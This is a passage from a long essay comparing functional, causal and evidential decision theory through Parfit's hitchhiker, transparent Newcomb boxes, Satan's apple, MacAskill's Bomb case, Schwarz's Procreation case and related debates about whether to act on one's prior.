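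The prior and the updated probabilities differ because the agent's policy affects how likely she is to reach the city. She has a 99% chance of reaching it if she would pay there and a 1% chance if she would not.

### What the driver's decision depends on

The agent's decision function takes the input "in the city, with the driver waiting to be paid" and returns her act there, either "pay" or "refuse". The driver's decision in the desert depends on the same output, because the driver bases it on a forecast of what the agent will do in the city.

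The agent makes this forecast herself, because she can't promise sincerely without working out what she would do in the city. The driver then judges whether she is sincere. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the driver as a predictor, which is equivalent if the agent knows herself well. Suppose instead that she sincerely expects to pay but changes her mind at the cash machine. She wasn't lying, so the driver very probably took her to the city, and she keeps the $1,000. In this case, the dependence of the driver's decision on her later choice is only as strong as her self-knowledge.

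Even an agent who accepts the dependence can refuse to pay. A follower of EDT agrees that people who would refuse hardly ever get out of the desert. But she has already conditioned on the fact that she got out, so the correlation between paying and rescue gives her no reason to pay now. An FDT agent does not condition on her rescue. She supposes that her function returns "refuse" for the input "in the city" and recalculates everything that depends on it, including the driver's decision. Even at the cash machine, she calculates that if she refuses, there is a 99% chance that she is dead in the desert, so she pays. Accepting the dependence was enough to make an agent cooperate in the twin dilemma, but here she must also give weight to an outcome that she knows did not happen.

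The prior-consistency rule matters in the city only because the driver can make mistakes. If the driver always predicted correctly who would pay, no one who would refuse would reach the city, so there would be no one there for the rule to restrain.

### The same case with two transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes is the same problem as the hitchhiker's. The figures bear this out:

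| | Hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gets the ride and pays, or sees box B full and leaves box A | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Agent gets the ride and refuses, or sees box B full and takes both | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Driver leaves the agent behind, or box B is empty and the agent takes box A | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Each figure in the right-hand column is $1,001,000 higher than the one beside it. The two policies for the boxes are worth $990,010 and $11,000, which again differ by $979,010. Adding the same amount to every outcome can't change which choice is best, so an expected-utility maximiser who pays the driver should also leave the $1,000 in box A.

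This holds for the version in which the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing box B full. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) describes a version by Gibbard and Harper in which the predictor forecasts whether the agent will take one box or two. That version excludes people whose dispositions would make a correct forecast impossible, such as someone who takes only box B if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. The policy that does well there is to take only box B, whether it is full or empty. If the predictor wrongly forecasts that someone with this policy will take both boxes, that person finds box B empty, leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing. In the version used here, an agent who finds box B empty can take the $1,000 without affecting anything else.

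According to Yudkowsky and Soares, some philosophers think one should pay the driver but take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They suggest that the verdicts differ because death in the desert is vivid in one story and the money on the table is vivid in the other, or because the hitchhiker's choice has moral overtones, since she would be betraying someone who saved her life. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust. That sensitivity also weakens the hitchhiker case as evidence for their own view. Someone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay out of gratitude, or because she promised, has given no reason to follow the prior. Newcomb's problem involves neither gratitude nor promises, and the same paper reports that the most common view there is that one should take both boxes.

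### Information and riches

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for leaving the $1,000, which they call the arguments from precommitment, the value of information and utility.

The argument about information starts from a common view in economics that a fully rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. An EDT agent breaks this rule when the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, where she can expect $11,000. If she wore a blindfold and the predictor knew it, she would face the original problem, take one box and expect $990,000. So she would pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold, while an FDT agent would pay nothing for it.

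The commonplace that an agent should never avoid free information applies only if nobody else acts on a forecast of what she will do with it. A kidnapper may release a hostage who has not seen his face and kill one who has, because he expects her to go to the police. A hostage who keeps her eyes shut is therefore not irrational, though she is avoiding free information. But this argument is about whether to look. It doesn't settle what a hostage should do if she has seen the kidnapper's face and he has released her anyway, which is much closer to the hitchhiker's position.

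Yudkowsky and Soares think the argument from utility gives the other two their force. FDT agents almost always see a full box and followers of CDT and EDT almost always see an empty one, so FDT agents end up richer. Suppose there are 1,000 agents who would take only box B if they saw it was full, and 1,000 who would take both boxes. About 990 of the one-boxers see a full box, compared with about 10 of the two-boxers. The one-boxers average $990,010 and the two-boxers $11,000. Among the agents who see a full box, though, the one-boxers get $1,000,000 and the two-boxers $1,001,000.

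Both comparisons are correct, and the dispute is over which one should guide an agent who is looking at a full box. The overall average includes agents in a position she knows she isn't in. Yudkowsky and Soares say that anyone would be delighted to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange if some other theory were correct. This is persuasive if the daughter has yet to meet the predictor. But if her parents learn that she is already standing in front of $1,001,000, the best further news would be that she took all of it.

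Causal decision theorists usually reply to arguments from riches that the predictor simply rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the problem is fair because the predictor responds only to what agents do, whatever theory leads them to do it. They concede that they have no formal definition of fairness. Someone could, for instance, punish anybody who acts as a particular FDT agent would. That agent would always lose, even though the punishment depends only on what people do.

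### From binding oneself to acting as if bound

The argument from precommitment bears most directly on the prior-consistency rule. Given enough warning, followers of CDT and EDT would both precommit to leaving box A. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that if precommitting to an act is rational, so is behaving predictably as though one had precommitted. Precommitting takes foresight and often money, and an FDT agent gets the same result without doing it.

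The inference is doubtful because signing an enforceable contract in the desert would cause the driver to take the hitchhiker, whether or not she seemed honest, while paying without a contract in the city doesn't cause her rescue. For someone who would otherwise refuse to pay, signing would be worth $989,000, because she would lose $1,000 for certain instead of an expected $990,000. To treat paying like signing, she has to believe that the driver's decision depended on what she does now, and keep counting the danger she has escaped. An EDT agent accepts that paying and rescue are correlated but still refuses, because she no longer counts that danger. The argument therefore needs the prior as a premise, so it can't justify using the prior.

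In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares responds to a similar objection from an anonymous correspondent. The correspondent grants that FDT is the best algorithm to have beforehand, but argues that someone who hears this and cares only about her own life from now on should do whatever is best given what she knows. Soares replies that anyone who can make lasting commitments should commit now to acting like an FDT agent in all future problems. Soares has done so, and feels able to take only one box when both are full without any special ritual, as people do when they keep a promise. This is good advice for someone who has yet to meet the predictor. It is less useful to an agent who never made the commitment and first hears of the game when the boxes are already full, since she can only reflect that she would have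 been glad to have made it.

### Satan's apple

Philosophers argued about self-binding long before FDT, sometimes using cases that involve no copies or predictors. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, finishing within an hour. She may keep whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in the Garden of Eden.

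Meacham assigns a utility of ½ to the first piece, which is half the apple, ¼ to the second, and so on, and −10 to expulsion. Whatever Eve does about the other pieces, taking the one in front of her adds its value to her total. If she is sure that no choice she makes will influence her later ones, she takes every piece and ends with 1 − 10 = −9, whereas refusing them all would have given her 0.

Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality requires Eve to take every piece. In their view, an agent only ever faces particular decisions, and if each of them is rational, the whole series can't be irrational. Eve does badly because she can't bind herself. If she could commit to taking the first million pieces and no more, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in the Garden. The commitment would have to be very firm, because even with an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking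 each later piece, she would almost certainly take infinitely many.

To make this conclusion easier to accept, they replace Eve with an infinite line of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so she should recommend taking piece 37. They note that an evidential decision theorist could disagree if the advisers were similar, because refusing her piece would make adviser 37 more confident that the others had refused theirs. As causal decision theorists, they reject this reasoning. This is the same disagreement as in the twins case, but with infinitely many players. Bartha, Barker and Hájek return to the puzzle in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* and show that a series of trades can drain money from such agents, even though their preferences have no obvious defect.

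### Meacham against the Binding Principle

Meacham draws a general claim, the Binding Principle, from this defence of Eve. It holds that if a decision theory has counterintuitive results only for agents who can't bind themselves, those results don't count against the theory. Under this principle, EDT's poor results with transparent boxes wouldn't count against it, because an EDT agent who could bind herself would do so before looking. But the principle wouldn't rule out the same objection to CDT in the original Newcomb's problem if the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, because any binding would come too late.

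Meacham rejects the principle because an agent who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different decision problem. Telling Eve that she would have been fine if she could bind herself only tells her that she would have been fine in a different situation. Meacham compares this with how some defenders of CDT respond to cases where every choice looks wrong as soon as the agent makes it. They say the problem disappears for agents who can choose at random. Meacham replies that randomising would be useful, but so would omniscience, and nobody excuses a theory for failing everyone who isn't omniscient.

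A weaker principle does seem right to Meacham. If no decision rule could avoid a bad result without binding, the result is no fault of any particular rule. But some rules do avoid the result, and Meacham constructs one. A "comprehensive strategy" assigns an act to every combination of beliefs, values and options that an agent might have. Meacham scores such a strategy by its "committal expected utility":

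$$\text{CoEU}(CS)=\sum_i ic(w_i : CS)\,iu(w_i)$$

*CS* is the strategy, the *w*ᵢ are the possible worlds, and *iu* gives the agent's initial utilities. The term *ic*(*w*ᵢ : *CS*) is her initial probability for a world on the supposition that she follows the strategy, and one can read this supposition causally or evidentially. The agent performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to her present situation. She need not have made a plan or have special willpower.

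This is very close to the prior-consistency rule and does not use subjunctive dependence. Meacham considers the objection that an agent should do what seems reasonable by her current probabilities, not her initial ones. He replies that the objection is circular if "reasonable" means what standard decision theory prescribes. If it means what the new rule prescribes, an agent who follows the rule is already being reasonable. Meacham thinks we can compare the two theories only by how plausible their verdicts are.

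The rule has a mixed record on that test, as Meacham acknowledges. Eve stays in the Garden if she follows it. In its evidential form, the rule also requires an agent facing a full box to leave the $1,000, which Meacham lists among its counterintuitive results. And it requires an alcoholic to go to a bar she likes for its atmosphere, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even if she believes she will probably drink once there.

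Meacham's objection to the Binding Principle seems correct, but it supports sticking to plans more than acting on the prior. Eve learns nothing that bears on her payoffs, so a plan made at the tenth piece would save her just as well as one made at the start. Neither the apple case nor Meacham's argument shows that an agent should keep to her initial probabilities after learning something important.

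Schwarz denies that an agent's choices have to add up to the best plan. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses a case of Arif Ahmed's in which an agent plays a version of Newcomb's problem and then bets on whether the predictor was right. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. Betting that he was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that he was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. On Schwarz's version of CDT, she takes one box and then bets that he was right, which should bring her $125. Yet taking both boxes and betting that he was wrong would pay $50 more whichever prediction he had made ($175 instead of $125, or −$25 instead of −$75).

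Schwarz thinks this is no defect, because an agent controls only her present choice and should treat her later choices like those of another person. Evaluating whole plans therefore assumes control she doesn't have. This reply fits the hitchhiker well, since once she is in the city, her promise and the driver's response are both settled, and she controls only whether to pay. Anthony DiGiovanni also objects to norms that apply across time.

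### Gauthier, Parfit and McClennen on keeping to a plan

David Gauthier comes closer to saying that one should act as if bound. As Darwall explains, Gauthier starts from the claim that the rule "always maximise your utility" is self-defeating, because people who follow it do worse by its own standard when others refuse to make agreements with them, as they often will. Gauthier therefore recommends "constrained maximisation", under which people keep a mutually beneficial agreement even when breaking it would bring them more utility. As with the hitchhiker, this works only if others can tell to some extent who will keep an agreement.

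Parfit (2001) objects that a disposition can be rational to acquire but irrational to act on. In Parfit's example, you have made yourself someone who carries out threats, and you regularly threaten to explode a bomb to enslave me. My best defence is to become someone who ignores threats, since you can partly tell what I am like and will see that threatening me is useless. I do so, but in a momentary lapse you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. If it is always rational to act on a disposition that one could reasonably expect to be best, I should keep the coconut and die. Gauthier at one time accepted this, but later held only that it is rational to act on a disposition if we have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better.

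Gauthier states the later view more exactly in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). One of the principles MacIntosh lists from that paper rules out carrying out an intention when a person expects that doing so will leave her worse off than if she had never formed it. The hitchhiker passes this test because she would probably have died if she had never intended to pay, so even after paying she is better off by nearly $1,000,000. Someone who ignores a threat and gets blown up for it fails the test.

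Once the hitchhiker is in the city, she has two reasons to pay the driver, which Gauthier's test distinguishes but the case itself does not. The first is that, given everything she now knows, her life has gone better than it would have if she had never had the plan to pay. The second is that paying is part of the policy that was best by her prior, however things have turned out.

Gauthier's test and the prior-optimal policy give different answers in a blackmail case from Yudkowsky and Soares. A blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the victim, unless the victim sends $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and 0.09% of the time she wrongly predicts this of someone who would refuse. Someone disposed to pay always gets the threat and loses $1,000, while someone disposed to refuse loses $1,000,000 with probability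 0.0009, or $900 on average. So an FDT agent refuses even after receiving the threat and knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake, and loses $1,000,000 to avoid paying $1,000. By Gauthier's test the agent should pay, because the intention to refuse has left her far worse off than if she had never had it. Someone who agrees with Gauthier here can still pay the driver, but not on the grounds that one must always follow the prior-optimal policy.

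Edward McClennen also defends keeping to plans, which he calls "resolute choice". His *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* discusses Gauthier's thesis that it can be rational to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of maximising one's own utility. For McClennen, a resolute agent lets a plan she has adopted govern her later choices, and the plan has to be defensible both when she makes it and when she carries it out. An agent who coordinates with her later self doesn't need to spend resources on locks, contracts and other binding devices, and both selves value the savings. The hitchhiker in the city can accept this justification because the plan saved her life, but it would be much harder to offer to the blackmail victim.

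Meacham points out that Gauthier's and McClennen's proposals require the agent to have actually committed herself earlier. FDT and Meacham's own rule do not require this, and they also cover someone who faces a full box without ever having thought about predictors, for whom "acting as if bound" means following a plan she never made.

Even if it was rational to bind myself, it doesn't follow that it is rational to act as if I were bound. That inference is easiest to defend when the agent did form the plan and has already received what the plan was meant to secure. The hitchhiker who pays meets both conditions.

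### Advising an agent or designing one

In *Coherent Care*, Demski distinguishes three views of what decision theory is for. On the naturalist view, it describes agency as we find it in the world. The other two views are about how an agent should choose. On the advice view, a theorist looks at an agent's beliefs, values and options at a single moment, which Demski calls a decision-point, and says what she should do. On the design view, the theorist builds a decision procedure, which returns an action for any decision-point, and tests how well it does in a decision problem. A decision problem takes a procedure, runs it at one or more decision-points, and produces a course of events. In the transparent-box problem, for example, the predictor runs the procedure on the case of a full box before deciding whether to fill one.

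One way to reconcile the two sides is to say that they answer different questions: it is right to take both boxes, but also right to be the kind of agent who takes one. MacAskill says something similar about defecting against a twin. Demski rejects this compromise, arguing that good advice shouldn't put an agent's decisions in conflict and that the advice view provides no way to check whether an agent could be in the situation described.

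Demski's example is a world where a genetic lesion causes both smoking and cancer, so smokers get cancer more often even though smoking is harmless. CDT agents who enjoy smoking all smoke, with or without the lesion, so smoking is not evidence of cancer among them. The problem therefore can't give a CDT agent true beliefs about people like herself, and it seems unfair to judge a theory by what it recommends to someone with false information. Demski therefore asks that a problem be "calibrated" for a procedure, meaning roughly that the beliefs given to the procedure match what happens when it runs. The essay offers two definitions of calibration.

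Under "observation calibration", each consultation of the procedure comes with an observation, and the agent's beliefs must equal the true probabilities given that observation, unless the observation has probability zero. The transparent boxes problem meets this condition whether the agent takes one box or two. An agent who sees a full box is certain that it is full, and she is right whenever the box is real. The predictor may also consult the procedure about a full box that will never exist, but this doesn't count as misinforming the agent.

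"Subjective-state calibration" is stricter because it also covers consultations that the predictor only imagines. An imagined agent who is certain that she sees a full box may be wrong, so the problem fails the condition for some procedures. Demski fixes the problem by having the agent believe only that she sees what appears to be a full box, and by requiring her to assign the right probability to being imaginary.

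The two conditions lead to the same act in front of a full box, for different reasons. If observation calibration is enough, she knows that the box is full, and Demski concludes that she should still leave the $1,000 because procedures that leave it have higher average utility. This conclusion doesn't follow from the calibration condition alone, but from Demski's further stated assumption that one should judge procedures by their average performance over the whole problem. That average uses the probabilities from before the predictor filled the box. A designer has an excellent reason to use it, because she builds the procedure before the predictor examines it. An agent already looking at $1,001,000 can agree that she would have designed herself to leave $1,000 of it behind, and still ask why she should now judge her choice as a designer would.

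Under subjective-state calibration, an agent who updates can reason like the possible simulation in Cooper and colleagues' treatment of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor always imagines her choice exactly once, and real and imagined choices count equally. If she would leave box A, which holds $1,000, there are 0.99 real full boxes for each imagined one, so she should think it about 50% likely that she is imaginary. If she would take both boxes, there is only 0.01 of a real full box for each imagined one, so she should think it about 99% likely. If she is imaginary, leaving box A raises the chance that the real box gets its $1 million from 1% to 99%, which is worth about $979,000 to the real agent. If she is real, leaving box A costs her $1,000. As long as she cares what the real agent receives, she leaves it because of what she currently believes.

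Demski favours observation calibration as the more general condition, though he allows that the two may be equally expressive. He considers it a real drawback of UDT that someone has to supply its prior, whereas CDT and EDT need only the agent's present beliefs. The hitchhiker case also shows a limit to the reasoning about imaginary agents. The driver reads her face and need not imagine anyone in the city. Only the hitchhiker had to picture that scene, while deciding in the desert whether she could honestly promise to pay. If she can tell standing at a cash machine from imagining it, she knows that she is real and has already been rescued.

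## A bomb in plain sight, and a choice one's father also faced

The hitchhiker who pays the driver loses $1,000 and keeps her life. Critics of FDT have looked for cases where following a shared function makes the agent lose far more and gain nothing. The best-known case is Bomb, which MacAskill describes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*.

An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to predict her choice. The predictor would put a bomb in Left if she expected the agent to take Right, and would leave it empty if she expected the agent to take Left. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and so planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe and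 will never face another prediction, so she can't gain a useful reputation.

### The price of each policy

Assume for now that the simulated agent saw what the real one sees, a bomb in Left and the note. Let *D* be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for her as burning to death. If she is disposed to take Left in this situation, she almost always finds Left empty and takes it for nothing. If she is disposed to take Right, she almost always finds the bomb and pays. By the prior, the policies are worth

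$$\text{Left: } -10^{-24}D\qquad\qquad \text{Right: } -(1-10^{-24})\times\$100\approx-\$100$$

Under the prior, paying is better only if *D* is more than about $10²⁶, or a hundred trillion trillion dollars. If *D* is $1,000,000, the figure for death in the hitchhiker's case, her expected loss from taking Left under that prior is a billionth of a billionth of a dollar.

Once she has seen the bomb, taking Left costs *D* and taking Right costs $100. With *D* at $1,000,000, Right is better by $999,900, so she takes it under both CDT and EDT. Under FDT, she supposes that her function returns "Left" for the input "bomb in Left, with a note". The simulation would then have taken Left too, and the box would almost certainly be empty, so she takes Left and the bomb burns her.

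The case depends on the predictor's extraordinarily low error rate. If *D* is $1,000,000, the two policies break even when the predictor errs about once in 10,000 cases. With the 99% accurate predictor from Newcomb's problem, being disposed to take Left would cost $10,000 on average, compared with $99 for Right, so even an FDT agent would pay to take Right.

MacAskill's objection rests on a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring should choose the act with the highest utility. MacAskill adds that a similar principle would cover near-certainty. With *D* at $1,000,000, an agent who updates should pay the $100 even if she is far from certain that the bomb is real, as long as she gives it more than one chance in 10,000.

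Several commenters rightly point out that the same principle forbids the hitchhiker to pay the driver, and that nobody who followed it could make a credible promise. MacAskill therefore can't use the principle as common ground. But someone can pay the driver and still refuse to take Left in Bomb. By Gauthier's test, the hitchhiker should pay because her plan saved her life, whereas the agent in Bomb has gained nothing from a disposition to take Left and now faces the bomb because of it.

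### What the simulation sees

Wei Dai notices that the set-up doesn't specify whether the simulated agent saw a bomb or an empty Left box. If she saw an empty box, she would have taken Left, as anyone would, and the predictor could have planted a bomb only by mistake. The prediction then doesn't depend on what the real agent does when she sees a bomb. She can follow the policy "Left if it is empty, Right if there is a bomb", which costs 10⁻²² dollars on average and beats both policies above, so FDT agrees with MacAskill. Bomb is a counterexample only if the predictor worked out what the agent would do on seeing a bomb.

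In that version the agent may wonder whether she is the simulation. How likely that is depends on what she would do, if real and simulated sightings of the bomb count equally. If she would take Left, there are 10²⁴ simulated sightings for every real one. If she would take Right, there is about one simulated sighting for every real one, so she should put the chance at one half. Taking Left would then be as likely to kill her as to save her real counterpart $100, so she should take Right. One commenter thinks she is almost certainly simulated and should take Left for that reason, but the possibility that she is simulated supports taking Left only if she was already disposed to take it and cares what happens to the real agent.

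MacAskill can in any case stipulate that the agent knows she is real, perhaps because the predictor worked from a description without simulating any experiences. Then her reason for taking Left has to come from the prior.

### A gambler who can still withdraw

Defenders of FDT reply that people who would take Left almost never meet a bomb. Demski compares the objection to criticising a gambling strategy because it sometimes loses. A commenter who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* compares it to calling the passengers of a crashed plane morons for boarding.

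The gambler and the passengers had already acted when the bad news came, whereas the agent in Bomb still has to choose. She is more like a passenger at the gate who can see that a wing has fallen off. A defender could answer that readiness to take Left affects how often Left contains a bomb, while people's readiness to board broken planes doesn't affect how often planes break. That is a reason to become someone who takes Left, but the agent can already see the bomb in it.

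*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that the dependence between agent and predictor settles Newcomb's problem in favour of one-boxing. That dependence doesn't settle Bomb, because MacAskill can accept it and still reject the use of the prior.

Another commenter thinks the case relies on a known weakness in human judgement. Most people wouldn't press a button that pays $100 but carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, though they take much greater risks for much less. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and raising the error rate. At 1%, a disposition to take Left costs $10 on average and a disposition to take Right costs $99. The FDT agent who finds the fine in Left pays $1,000 when she could have paid $100. This is far less shocking, so horror does explain some of the force of Bomb, but she is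 still knowingly throwing away $900.

A small addition to the prior shows how little subjunctive dependence contributes to the case for the prior-consistency rule. Suppose the agent began by giving one chance in a billion to the possibility that the predictor is a fraud who plants a bomb and leaves everybody the same note. With *D* at $1,000,000, this adds a tenth of a cent to the average cost of being disposed to take Left, which remains by far the better policy. When she sees the bomb, a fraud is 10¹⁵ times as likely as an honest mistake, given her disposition. She is practically certain that nobody ever modelled her and that nothing in the past depends on what she does, but under FDT she still takes Left. The argument for the rule began from the claim that another process computes the agent's function, yet the rule still applies when she has overwhelming evidence that no such process exists.

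### Judging acts or judging dispositions

Demski judges procedures by their average performance over a whole problem. He insists on counting the trillion-trillion-to-one odds because they are part of how the Bomb scenario puts agents in front of a bomb.

MacAskill objects to this standard with a choice of sandwiches. I used to expect that I would prefer avocado to hummus, but I have since tasted both and prefer hummus. Avocado is the better choice according to my prior, yet I should obviously take the hummus. Demski answers that the prior ranks policies, and "take whichever you turn out to like" ranks above "take avocado regardless". He is right about sandwiches, because which ones are available doesn't depend on what I would do if my tastes were different. But his answer doesn't help in Bomb, where the policy that is best according to the prior differs from the choice that is best after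 updating.

MacAskill's more general complaint is that the standard evaluates procedures when it should evaluate acts. In chess, checkmate settles who has won, while "don't bring your queen out too early" is advice on how to win. A theory of which acts are right differs from a procedure worth following in the same way. If FDT is a procedure, it doesn't compete with CDT as an account of right acts, and whether it is worth following depends on the world. For example, nobody should want to follow it in a world that burns its followers at the stake. For human beings, the best procedure is probably a collection of rough rules that resembles none of the theories.

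Demski replies that one can evaluate something narrower, the output of an algorithm for a given input. He thinks the levels ought to agree, so that the best procedure follows the best policy, which takes the best acts. This ideal is attractive, but it doesn't determine which level should take priority when they conflict. In Bomb, one could keep the levels in agreement by judging the act by the prior, or give up that agreement and pay the $100.

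### A son who would rather exist

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, describes a case called Procreation. A man is deciding whether to have a child, and he knows that having one would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He greatly values existing, even miserably, and if FDT's output were "don't", he would quite possibly never have existed. So under FDT he has the child, and his life is much worse than that of a man who follows CDT.

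Suppose a happy life scores 100 for him, a miserable one 10, and never existing 0. Let *r* be the probability that his father's choice depended on the output he is now considering, and suppose that he would have been born if it did not. Having the child is worth 10 and refusing is worth (1 − *r*) × 100, so under FDT he has the child if *r* is above 0.9. If the miserable life scored 50, the threshold would be 0.5. Once he takes into account that he exists, refusing is worth 100 and having the child is worth 10.

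But the father and the son may not be computing the same thing. In the FDT formula, the agent intervenes on the output for his own beliefs and observations, and the father's were different. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* shows how much this matters with a prisoner's dilemma between two clones, one of whom learns that she is a guard and the other that she is an inmate. The guard gets 4 and the inmate 3 if both cooperate, but 0 and −1 if both defect. Because the two roles have different inputs, each FDT agent treats the other's choice as fixed, and both defect. The essay's remedy is to choose a single policy covering both roles, as UDT1.1 does. A commenter points out that Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer this formulation of FDT.

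The remedy doesn't restore Procreation. If a policy can prescribe different actions for father and son, the son would most like "have a child if you are my father, refuse if you are me". To get Schwarz's result, the two men need the same input as well as the same function. Soares's notes on Carlsmith suggest that they might have the same input if both reduce their situations to one simple problem, "a child would make me miserable, and my father probably faced this choice".

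But if the first man in the line knows that his own father faced no such choice, he has nothing to gain from having a child, so he refuses and the line never starts. Two commenters on Schwarz's post conclude that the case is impossible. Schwarz replies that the son only has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice, and that CDT and EDT can deal with the case without paradox. The story is then consistent, provided somebody early in the line was wrong about his father or had a child for some other reason.

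### Whether the comparison is fair

In *The Omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 1*, Heighn objects that Schwarz gives FDT and CDT different problems. In Schwarz's version, the father follows FDT whichever theory the son follows, so a son who follows CDT exists without having to procreate himself. In Heighn's version, Procreation\*, the father followed the same theory as the son, so sons who follow FDT live miserably and most who would follow CDT are never born.

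This is a fairer contest between the theories as inheritances, but a CDT follower who does exist still has 100 available and takes it. Heighn's opponent, the blogger omnizoid, makes a similar point about predictors who decide whether to create someone. People make decisions only after they exist, and by then their existence is certain. Heighn answers in *The Omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 5* that if the predictor implemented your decision procedure, your decision also took place in the predictor's head before you existed. That may well be true, and it explains why people with one disposition exist more often than people with another, but it doesn't give the person who exists anything further to gain.

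Critics and defenders of FDT agree that such comparisons of how well each theory's followers do prove little by themselves. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* and a reply to *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* both note that one can invent a world where the followers of a given theory do badly.

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, gives a less arbitrary example, Newcomb's Revenge. A transparent box holds $1,000. A demon has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she found that the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem, and nothing if the agent would take only one. Everybody takes both boxes in the Revenge, but people who would take one box in the original usually get only $1,000. Schwarz sees no reason to call this less fair than the original. One commenter replies that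 vengeful demons are rare, whereas people reward trustworthiness every day.

Schwarz assumes that FDT agents one-box in the original problem. But that should depend on their prior, because the demon in the Revenge also responds to their output for the original problem. With 99% accuracy in both games, one-boxing in the original gains $979,000 there and loses $980,000 in the Revenge, so an FDT agent who thought the two games equally likely would take both boxes in each. If we judge a theory over every situation in which someone consults its function, as its defenders ask, the right answer to Newcomb's problem depends on how common each kind of demon is, even for an agent who is certain that she is in the original problem.

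### Schwarz's referee report

In his report on the FDT paper, Schwarz recommended major revisions, but the journal's editors rejected the paper. In the blog post, he separates the paper's faults from his reasons for thinking the theory is wrong.

In one blackmail case, paying $1 would save the victim from ruin. FDT recommends refusing, and Schwarz objects, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." A commenter points out that FDT recommends paying if the blackmailer is unreliable enough. If ruin costs $100,000 and the blackmailer threatens more than one in 100,000 of the people who would refuse, paying is the better policy. Schwarz accepts this, but the objection still holds if the blackmailer is more reliable. Schwarz also admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

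Schwarz thinks a better way to get the benefits of FDT is to change what agents care about. A CDT agent who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own will cooperate. One proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will be a poor target for blackmail. Defenders of FDT object that this replaces the problem with an easier one, which is fair if the question is what a selfish agent should do. But Schwarz is asking how to build agents who do well in a world like ours, and changing their values may work perfectly well for that purpose.

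The report's main technical complaint is that the paper conflates what would happen if the agent did something with what would happen if FDT recommended it. In the blackmail case, most of the value of refusing comes from scenarios with no threat, where the agent never refuses anything. Schwarz therefore doubts the paper's claim that a theorem by James Joyce, which derives expected utility from simpler rules of preference, carries over to FDT. The theorem requires an agent who supposes an act to suppose that she performs it. It also requires her probabilities to stay coherent, and they may not if she supposes a mathematical falsehood while remaining sure of basic arithmetic.

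Another of Schwarz's questions applies to Procreation. When an agent supposes that FDT gives a different output for one problem, does she hold its outputs for other problems fixed? If she doesn't, she may choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. A son whose situation differs from his father's would be choosing his act because of the advantages of his father's.

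### Updating when one might not have existed

One thought experiment seems to show that updating itself fails when a choice affects who is there to make it. A woman wakes in 2100 after a long suspension, and a predictor hands her a button that costs her $1 to press. He explains that she gets the button only if humanity has flourished and he expected her to press it, or if humanity has died out and he expected her not to. Otherwise she would have woken without it, so the version of her holding the button might not have existed.

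Suppose the two fates were equally likely and the predictor is 99% accurate. Given that she has the button, the chance that humanity flourished is 99% if she presses it and 1% if she doesn't. If she conditions on both having the button and her act, she presses, as though she could save humanity for a dollar. Under the prior, humanity's chances are one half whatever she does, and a disposition to press costs her 50 cents on average, so the prior-optimal policy is not to press.

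Planning from the prior does better than EDT here, as it did with the letter about termites. But CDT gives the same answer while still updating. The CDT agent updates on having the button, sees that pressing it has no effect on what happened to humanity, and keeps her dollar. EDT's mistake was to treat the act as evidence, and an agent can avoid that mistake without going back to the prior.

A proposed repair keeps the prior probabilities but assigns zero to every world where the decision-maker doesn't exist. It fails in the button case, because she will have the button half the time whichever policy she follows, and she would rather have it in a world where humanity flourished. The zero is also arbitrary, and a different score for those worlds could change what she chooses in other cases.

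Under FDT, the son's decision in Procreation also depends on how he values never existing. If he thinks it is no worse than a miserable life, he refuses to have the child, however closely his father's choice was tied to his. If he updates on his own existence, he doesn't need to compare the two. In the discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, one participant suggests that such updating may be correct for people whose values refer to themselves in particular. The son's values do, since he wants his own life to go well and doesn't care how many people like him exist.

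His prior is also a strange thing to be loyal to. When the hitchhiker made her promise in the desert, she was unsure whether she would live, but the son has never been unsure whether he would exist. If he accepts a miserable life because of his prior, he is acting on probabilities that describe a state of ignorance he was never in and could never have planned from.

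## Counterfactual mugging: paying after a coin toss is lost

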